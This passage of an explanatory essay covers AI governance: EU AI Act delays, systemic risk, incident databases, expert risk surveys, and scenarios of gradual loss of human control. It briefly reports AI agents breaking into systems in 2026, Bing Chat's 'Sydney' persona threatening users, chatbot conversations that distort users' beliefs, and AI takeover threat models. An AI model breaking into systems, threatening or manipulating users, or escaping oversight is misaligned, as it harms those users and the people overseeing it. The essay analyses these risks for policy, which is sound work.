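The slippage Leicht describes has mostly affected other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, but did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

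The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, on the grounds that codes have little legal effect anyway. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the Code, the most detailed set of rules for AI models in any jurisdiction they studied, binds only the companies that sign it. The amendments strengthened the law in at least one way, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

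Delaying the high-risk rules gave companies and national authorities more time to prepare, and many authorities needed it. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervision, according to Yicai. But the delay also postponed rules for banks, employers and public authorities that rely on AI to make decisions. Much of the risk that testing a single model cannot reveal comes from these uses.

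### Does systemic risk sit inside one model?

The main criticism of the Act is that it treats systemic risk as a property of single models, although much of that risk comes from the links between models, platforms and institutions. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The table lists these levels and adds the part of EU law that most closely corresponds to each.

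| Where the risk arises | Example | Closest EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| A single model that many products use | The same bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation | The AI Act's duties for providers, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
| Several models that fail together | Banks' models react to a shock in the same way and make it worse | Each provider's assessment of its own model |
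| A model built into a platform | The chatbot Grok produces sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X | The AI Act and the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms |
| A model built into an institution | Police software repeats past bias when it assigns patrols | The delayed rules for high-risk uses |

The hardest failures for a provider to find are those that involve several models at once. Suppose five banks use trading models from five different providers, and each model wrongly sells in one market shock out of 100. If the models make their mistakes independently, at least three of them will sell together in about one shock in 100,000. If all five learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, this will happen in one shock in 100. Each provider would measure the same 1% error rate in both cases, even though the models are about a thousand times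 more likely to sell together in the second.

The definition also leaves out some risks from single models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that, on the most plausible reading, a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse. Advanced models state falsehoods less often than older ones, so widespread misinformation from AI errors may not qualify, however much harm it does. A model can also stop being one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if people use it as before and it is just as dangerous.

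A defender of the Act can reply that a regulator needs a named party to hold responsible. No single company is responsible for the similarity between five banks' models, so a general duty to prevent them from failing together would be hard to enforce. A regulator can find and fine a provider, which has control over its model. Schwab and colleagues explain that duties attached to a model fall on its developer, while duties attached to a finished system can reach the company that uses it. The break-ins fit this reply well because, although hundreds of agents combined in a way that nobody had planned, they all worked for OpenAI, which could have stopped them.

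Hacker and colleagues agree that a clear threshold can spare small companies and direct enforcement towards the most likely sources of danger. But they object that the Act treats this practical choice about whom to regulate as if it described where systemic risk comes from. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which providers have the strictest duties.

That seems the better arrangement, and financial regulation offers a partial model. After 2008, the United States made individual banks hold more capital and set up a council to monitor the connections between firms. The AI Office could do both jobs if it had the mandate and the staff. It could require providers to disclose which datasets, base models and cloud services they share, test several models on the same emergency scenario, and then order particular companies to make changes. Each company would be responsible for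 carrying out its order, even though no single company had created the risk.

### How many others have a comparable duty?

Few other jurisdictions have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "middle powers" up to July 30, 2026. They define these as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but influence how people use AI. The twenty include the EU but not China or the United States, where a few states have their own laws. Sixteen had at least one provision on assessing systemic risk from general-purpose AI, but only four had put any such provision into binding law.

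| Jurisdiction | Who has a binding duty to assess risk |
|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| South Korea | AI businesses, including developers and companies that use AI |
| Australia | Suppliers of certain internet services |
| Brazil | Courts that use AI, and distributors of AI-generated campaign material |

Only the EU and South Korea impose such a duty on developers across the whole economy, and only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Japan address all four areas in the survey (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting) but have no binding law in any of them. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted laws that would require providers to assess risks, but their legislatures have not passed them.

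Assessments are also of little use to a government that never sees them, yet fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority. Schwab and colleagues note that they based their categories partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. That bias cannot explain why most of the other jurisdictions rely on non-binding guidance and strategies.

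Countries without such laws may still benefit from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues discuss the view that companies can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra risk documents only for Europe. On the opposing view, the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so signatories will apply the measures worldwide. Each view is probably right about a different kind of duty. A company can easily send a risk report only to Brussels, but if it secures its test environments to satisfy the AI Office, it also makes it harder for its agents to break into a government website in Australia.

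## What incident records and expert surveys can show

Some people judge AI's dangers by recorded incidents, and they can cite databases with thousands of entries. Others think missing oversight is the larger danger, citing surveys in which experts rate weak governance and races between companies as serious risks. Neither source measures directly how dangerous AI is, because the databases include only what somebody noticed and published, and the surveys record what experts believe.

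### What the databases count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news coverage for AI incidents and for hazards that could lead to them. It recorded about 20 a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023 and 844 in one month in early 2024, according to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025). In October 2025, the AI Incident Database, which takes public submissions, held only 1,200 incidents from all years, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The 844 that the OECD monitor recorded in its busiest month equals 70% of that total. By June 2026, a tracker at MIT covered more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic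 risks from AI* (2026).

Part of the difference comes from definitions, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also excludes near misses. New York's RAISE Act once counted only events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage, before legislators replaced this with California's definition.

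Nobody has settled how to count repeated failures. Suppose 500 companies use the same hiring model and it wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants. A database could record one incident, 500 or 20,000, and each choice is defensible. Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to count, because it has no obvious date and often no single victim who would complain.

Companies miss failures in their own products too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. They also found no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although these systems are normal in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power.

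### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Abraham and colleagues name three things that determine how many incidents reach a database: how often a system causes harm each time people use it, how much people use it, and how likely somebody is to notice and report the harm. As a formula,

reports = uses × harmful events per use × share reported

In the invented example below, the number of reports quadruples in four different ways.

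| Invented case | Uses | Harmful events per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| More use | 40 million | 20 | 10% | 80 |
| More dangerous system | 10 million | 80 | 10% | 80 |
| More press attention | 10 million | 20 | 40% | 80 |
| Far more use of a safer system | 100 million | 8 | 10% | 80 |

A reader could not tell from the last column alone whether a product had become four times as dangerous or less than half as dangerous. The OECD's counts rose about fortyfold in six years, while AI use and press interest in AI also grew enormously. The rise therefore shows that more AI harm is reaching the news, but it does not show that a typical use of AI has become riskier.

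Cebrian and colleagues projected the OECD's incident counts to 2030 under three scenarios. Incidents exceed 2,500 a month in the worst scenario, reach about 1,000 in the middle one, and fall below current levels in the best. The researchers attribute the differences to how strongly governments regulate. But the past counts don't compare regulated with unregulated AI, so the effect of regulation is an assumption in these forecasts.

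Self-driving cars are a rare case in which outsiders know how much an AI system is used. California requires companies that test them to report every collision, and its records also show how many miles the cars drove. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. On average, each incident had seven or eight reports, which arrived 170 days after the event. More than half of the months had no incident at all. With so few cases, a single widely covered crash can look like a trend.

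For most AI products, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. To estimate the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio), Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars show programmers' interest, but they don't count fraudsters who pay for a commercial service.

Weak figures can still spread quickly. In early 2026 a blog post by the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a study. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, use the episode to warn that such statements need to be made carefully.

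### Six phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies face the same difficulty with a new disease. Many patients never take a test, and reports arrive late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments often could not calculate infection rates precisely but still had to decide what to do, so they judged which phase an outbreak had reached and matched their measures to it. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

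1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use does, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level, and the harm has become routine.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
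6. Rare, mitigated: cases are few and mild because the controls work.

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if criminals learn to get around a control. Different measures suit different phases. Early warning may be enough while cases are rare, but rapid expansion is a reason to require reports and audits.

To identify the phase, analysts correct the number of incidents for late reports, divide it by the amount of use, and remove the effect of press attention, estimated from Google searches. They then use statistical software to find periods in which the corrected rate behaves differently. Abraham and colleagues found that the software was not good enough to determine the phase by itself, and recommend that panels of experts decide with its help. This is sensible, but analysts can still disagree. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues chose a six-state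 model because they had already chosen six phases, and they accept that others might draw the boundaries elsewhere.

Correcting for disclosure delays would matter for the AI agent break-ins of 2026. The public learned of one case after another from late July to late September, so break-ins seemed to be increasing rapidly, but several had happened before the attack on Hugging Face. A chart of the cases by disclosure date would partly reflect how quickly companies were searching their records.

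The phases could also help test whether oversight works. If the rate of some harm per use fell in countries that introduced a rule but stayed high in similar countries that did not, the rule would be a likely cause. Engineers had probably solved the problem themselves if the rate fell everywhere at once. Raw counts cannot support this comparison, because a country that starts requiring reports will usually record more incidents even if nothing has become more dangerous.

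### How a supervisor's choices change the record

Even with good definitions, a supervisor may receive more reports than it can read. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor that could afford to handle only about half of the work that arrived. Each month, on average, it received 25 reports from the general public, 12 from organized public tests and 5 from experts. Every report had a cost, a level of potential damage d, and a score a between 0 and 1 for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. The priority of a report was

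p = log(1 + a × d)

They compared four policies, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months. They used the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity. The units of damage and cost are arbitrary.

| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost per report handled |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random choice | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
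| High priority, with a spread of risk types | 458 | 9.7 |

Handling the highest-priority reports first tripled the average damage addressed per report, compared with handling them in order of arrival. It also favoured reports from experts and organized tests over those from the public.

Another simulation included people's reactions to the supervisor. Groups had more incentive to report when the supervisor handled their reports more often than they expected, and less when it neglected them. Each risk became less common when the supervisor dealt with reports about it and more common again when it did not. Over time, experts' incentive to report grew while the public's shrank. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with content moderation and everyday use came back.

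Some invented figures illustrate how quickly this could happen. Suppose people expect the supervisor to read half of their reports, but it reads only a fifth, and their willingness to report falls by 15% a month as a result. After five months, willingness would reach the simulation's minimum, half its starting level. If the number of reports fell in proportion, the public would send 12 or 13 a month instead of 25. A supervisor that looked only at its inbox might conclude that everyday problems were fading while they were growing.

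The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues set the typical damage in experts' reports five times as high as in the public's, so a policy that prioritizes damage was bound to favor experts' reports. They also assumed that only the public reports problems with everyday use or content moderation. They got similar results when they tried the policies on about 150,000 real ChatGPT conversations containing toxic content. This tested only how the policies sort reports, because the data did not show whether people stop reporting when nobody answers.

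The mechanism is still plausible, and a supervisor could guard against it with little effort by reading a random tenth of all reports, whatever their priority. That would reveal problems in the submitted reports that the priority scores had missed. To learn about problems that people had stopped reporting, the supervisor would have to ask them directly.

### The MIT survey of experts

Surveys can cover dangers that have not yet produced an incident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares many separate AI risks. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 people from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.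 Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

The survey covered 24 types of risk over the five years to 2030, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they were to use the most severe level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey.

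They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives average probabilities of catastrophe for eight of the risks. It also classifies the harms by the form they usually take, which the survey did not do.

| Risk | Usual form of the harm | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
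|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Mostly sudden events | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Sudden events | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Gradual change | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Either | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | Gradual change | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | A condition behind other harms | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | A condition behind other harms | 14% | Between 5% and 10% |
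| False information | Mostly gradual change | 12.8% | 7% |

The business-as-usual figures for environmental harm and governance failure, and the lower figure for false information, come from PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the survey. Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigation, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

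### Diffuse and discrete risks

The surveyed experts gave the two highest probabilities of catastrophe to dangers that would mostly appear as discrete events. They gave a much lower probability to governance failure, the closest category to a governance vacuum. The order changes somewhat with mitigation, because three of the five risks that remain above 10% are gradual. Experts explained that inequality and concentrated power have deep economic causes that technical safeguards do not address.

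When the experts spread their points over all levels of harm, the average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. Those five include competitive dynamics, power centralization, and weapons and cyberattacks. Differences this small are almost no evidence of which risk is worse. The uncertainty ranges for the probabilities also overlap, at 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralization.

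A ranking would be hard to interpret even with exact numbers. If weak oversight let a terrorist group use AI to make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. It is also a mistake to compare weak oversight with the catastrophes it contributes to as if they were the same kind of thing. A condition that contributes to many catastrophes need not score higher than they do.

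The overlap also makes it impossible to add the figures up. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% probability of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same catastrophe. For this reason, MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures into one.

The difference between the two scenarios is more relevant to the argument about oversight. For the risks in the table with exact figures, mitigation lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe by about 30% to 60%. A broad effort that cut every danger by that much would prevent more catastrophes than eliminating any one danger, unless that danger accounted for a similar share of all catastrophes. The estimate fell most for competitive dynamics. One expert thought companies could reduce competitive pressure fairly easily by setting up a joint insurer and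 policing each other through it, much as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

However, "pragmatic mitigations" covers far more than public oversight, and the researchers described it only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different measures. The survey also asked experts to rate dangers and responsibilities, not which measures would work. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, says that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. That may be right, but it rests on the researchers' reasoning about companies' incentives rather than on the experts' ratings.

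### How much weight the experts' numbers can bear

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that industries such as nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. The comparison is limited because engineers in those industries can often calculate risks from records of how parts have failed, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

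The figures may be too high for several reasons. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Experts in a field also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. The researchers say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is the difference between 20% and 2%, which would justify quite different policies. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their figures do not contradict the survey, because they defined a catastrophe as at least around 800 million deaths, a much higher threshold than the survey used.

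The financial threshold for catastrophe is low enough to include outcomes that few people would compare to a million deaths. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year of work, the loss would be $100 billion, even in a future that was good overall. By that standard, an 11% chance of catastrophe from unemployment looks modest, and it is a different kind of danger from an 11% chance of a pandemic.

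Averages also hide disagreement. If half the experts put a risk at 3% and half at 40%, the average is 21.5%, an estimate none of them gave. The participants disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, and they still disagreed after seeing each other's answers. Far fewer people claimed expertise in environmental harm (34) than in governance failure (155).

The survey is good evidence that many specialists think serious harm could come from many sources, and that no single risk dominates their worries. Each of the 272 specialists could name three top concerns from the full list, and only 27% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. That spread fits the argument for general safeguards better than the argument for one narrow ban, although the survey cannot show that the specialists are right.

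### Scoring the rules themselves

In the 2026 forum post, an analyst measured the gap in governance directly by scoring 21 policy instruments from 0 (no mention of a risk) to 3 (provisions with a means of enforcement). The analyst divided the eight areas of risk into 29 narrower ones and scored each instrument on each of them. The 609 scores averaged 0.64.

Coverage was best for keeping AI systems under control, at 1.04, and worst for economic risks, at 0.30. Anthropic's voluntary framework scored 2.3 on control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act, but it had almost nothing on economic harm. The analyst concluded that rules follow what institutions already know how to do. TechTarget similarly argued that governments respond first to security threats because existing agencies can recognize them and take charge. Both arguments fit the survey's finding that inequality and concentrated power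 would remain dangerous after ordinary mitigation.

The average is a poor measure of a governance vacuum, though. If one binding law scored 3 on every risk and the other 20 documents scored 0, the average would be 3/21, or 0.14, far worse than the actual result, even though every risk would have an enforceable rule. The highest score that any binding rule in a given country reaches for each risk would be more useful. The analyst also left out most general law, such as labour, tax and competition law, which probably makes the economic gap look larger than it is. One person assigned all the scores but published the passages behind them so that others could check the scoring.

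Even a perfect score would measure only written rules and powers. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, the Federal Reserve had legal authority over mortgage lending but hardly used it.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of scientists, describes the resulting dilemma for governments. If they act early, they must rely on thin evidence and may choose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for good evidence, they may act too late.

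In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to this kind of argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of proof can prevent people from ever collecting that evidence.

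Casper and colleagues point out that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them. Casper and colleagues add that some harms are much easier to study than others. Researchers can test a model for openly racist statements in an afternoon, but they need far longer to establish its subtler biases or its effects on a society.

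A good record can also mislead people before a first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. If the chance of failure was the same each time, nine successes are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 28%:

(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

Engineers at the time had other evidence of danger, including warnings from colleagues, and the run of successes made that evidence easier to dismiss.

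Finally, Casper and colleagues worry that AI companies, which fund much of the research on AI, could delay regulation by calling for more research, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for years. They note that a well-known 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not refute the article, which also called for incident reporting and monitoring.

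The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor strongly criticize acting on predictions. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, the MIT survey's percentages should carry little weight in policy. In 2025 they argued instead for resilience, which means preparing to limit and recover from many kinds of harm and learning from observed harm. Aaron Wildavsky took much the same position on nuclear power.

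These two sides disagree less than they seem to. A policy of resilience relies on learning from observed harm, so it needs the disclosure by companies that Casper and colleagues want the law to require. They list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, and find that all seven governments they examined, including the EU, China and the United States, could do more. If the danger turns out to be small, a duty to report incidents will have added some paperwork. California later took roughly this approach with SB 53.

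Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about expensive measures, such as blocking a training run before anyone has been hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is better if the first serious failures are small enough to survive and easy enough to notice. Casper and colleagues have the better argument for dangers whose first clear example could be a catastrophe, because waiting for observed harm would mean letting the catastrophe happen first.

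### When a quiet record means something

Small incidents are most informative about large ones when both would have the same causes. The relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 was a precise warning of the accident at Three Mile Island, where the same kind of valve stuck open two years later. A thousand reports of chatbots inventing facts provide little evidence about whether an AI agent could take over a power grid. A database dominated by common, visible failures can draw attention away from rare ones with different causes.

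The absence of incidents is harder to interpret, and its meaning depends on the rules for reporting. Suppose some harm, if it is real, would occur four times a year on average, and an observer starts out thinking it equally likely to be real or imaginary. With a share q of cases reported, the chance of a year with no reports despite a real problem is

exp(−4q)

If the problem is real but only 5% of cases come to light, the chance of a year with no known cases is 82%. After such a year, an observer who thought the problem was 50% likely to be real should lower that probability only to 45%. If a law with inspections and penalties brings 90% of cases to light, the chance of a year with no known cases falls to about 3%, and the observer can lower the probability from 50% to about 3% as well.

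Compulsory reporting would therefore be useful to people who doubt that AI is very dangerous. At present, a lack of reported disasters is not strong evidence for their view, because too many cases could go unreported. Under a system as thorough as the one for American nuclear plants, several years with few reports would be good evidence that the kinds of incident it covers are rare.

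## Gradual loss of human control without an incident

Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe that builds up without any incident, so even a complete record of incidents would miss it. Companies, governments and individuals might hand more and more work and decisions to AI systems, each for sensible reasons, until people could no longer change the direction of their own societies. If this can happen, missing oversight is almost by definition more dangerous than any single incident, because there would be no incident to prevent or learn from. The absence of an incident also makes the idea hard to test.

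### Decisive and accumulative risk

Writers on existential risk have usually imagined a sudden disaster. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. Toby Ord used the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that hardly matter individually add up to a serious problem.

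Accumulative risk does not require superintelligence. Many limited AI systems could each damage one part of society, and damage to one part could weaken the others.

### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. By then, five kinds of harm have been growing for years:

1. **Manipulation.** AI assistants adapt propaganda to each person, and fakes are so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate.
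2. **Insecurity.** Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and people cannot tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
3. **Surveillance and loss of trust.** Democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
4. **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
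5. **Violations of rights.** AI systems single people out for unfair treatment, often without explanation.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to organize a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

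The arithmetic of such a process depends on how the harms combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world suffers one serious shock a year and that a healthy society fails to absorb one shock in 1,000. If each of the five harms triples that share, then with k harms present the share is

0.001 × 3ᵏ

| Invented case | Shocks that society cannot absorb | Chance of collapse in ten years |
|---|---|---|
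| No harms | 0.1% | 1% |
| One harm | 0.3% | 3% |
| Five harms that add up | 1.1% | 10% |
| Five harms that multiply | 24.3% | 94% |
| Five harms that multiply, one of them repaired | 8.1% | 57% |

An agency responsible only for surveillance, studying a society with no other harms, would see surveillance raise the risk from 1% to 3%. It could easily miss the danger, as bank examiners did before 2008 when they checked one firm at a time. But the result assumes that the harms multiply the risk. If each harm adds only as much as it would alone, five of them bring the risk to 10%, which is serious but much lower.

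There is evidence for several of the separate harms. Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of spyware against civil society in Poland. The idea that the harms would multiply is conjecture, and she proposes computer simulations to examine it.

The trigger is a weak point in the scenario. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could cause a collapse once society is fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show this happening. It also ends in an incident, and a government that prevented the attack would at least gain time to repair some of the earlier damage.

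On May 6, 2010, leading US share indices fell abruptly, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value, then recovered within half an hour. One large sell order had set off a wave of selling by trading algorithms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this "Flash Crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders had spent years automating the market before it failed in minutes. The crash is good evidence that slow automation can create a hidden weakness, but poor evidence for irreversible collapse, since prices recovered so quickly. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, but in a slow decline there would be no obvious moment to trigger such a safeguard.

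Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that disruption can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a connected world would be unable to recover from a collapse.

### Gradual disempowerment

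*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a second account, in which no single incident triggers the loss of control. It starts from two reasons why institutions broadly serve people. First, people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep those people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do the work instead, both reasons become weaker, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

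Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards AI that is cheaper and faster than human staff, and to put companies that insist on close human supervision at a disadvantage. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and consumers would have less influence over what companies produce.

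There is plenty of historical evidence for the incentive to automate, but the claim that AI will replace nearly all human labour is a forecast, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into others. People who lose their wages might also live on shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their initial wealth.

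Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea might one day spread without human followers.

The best example so far of AI systems passing on a pattern of behaviour is Sydney, a hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text are enough to make some other companies' models imitate it. However, people did most of the spreading, and it caused little harm.

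Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and kept order with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to listen to voters and less to fear from them.

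Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison but goes too far in describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that spend oil money on public services, although their citizens cannot vote their rulers out. They better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

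Norway is a counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. Dependence on citizens' taxes is therefore only one influence on how governments behave.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

The most direct data are about individuals. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

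Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, a risk of seriously distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The study mostly measured the potential for such effects, since researchers usually can't see what a user does afterwards. Researchers did see some actual effects, such as users who sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

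Moderate or severe cases became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also rated the flagged conversations more positively than average. This fits the claim that competition can reward products that weaken people's control, because a company that trained its models only to please users might make the problem worse.

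None of this shows that institutions are becoming less responsive to people. A person may rely on a chatbot to write love letters and still vote, strike and pay taxes as before. The study offers evidence about one possible contributor to gradual disempowerment, but the larger process is still a prediction.

### How losses could spread, and what could slow them

The economy, culture and the state may keep each other in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on each other can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could use the money to weaken the rules against it, which would let them profit even more.

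Remedies can move the problem from one area to another. If AI takes people's jobs, government payments would keep them out of poverty, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

A simple model shows when such losses stay limited. Suppose people lose L points of influence in one area, and every point lost causes k further points of loss elsewhere. The total is

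L + kL + k²L + … = L / (1 − k)

provided that k is below 1. With L = 10 and k = 0.9, the total is 100 points, which on a scale of 100 means that people lose everything. With k = 0.5, it is only 20. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left.

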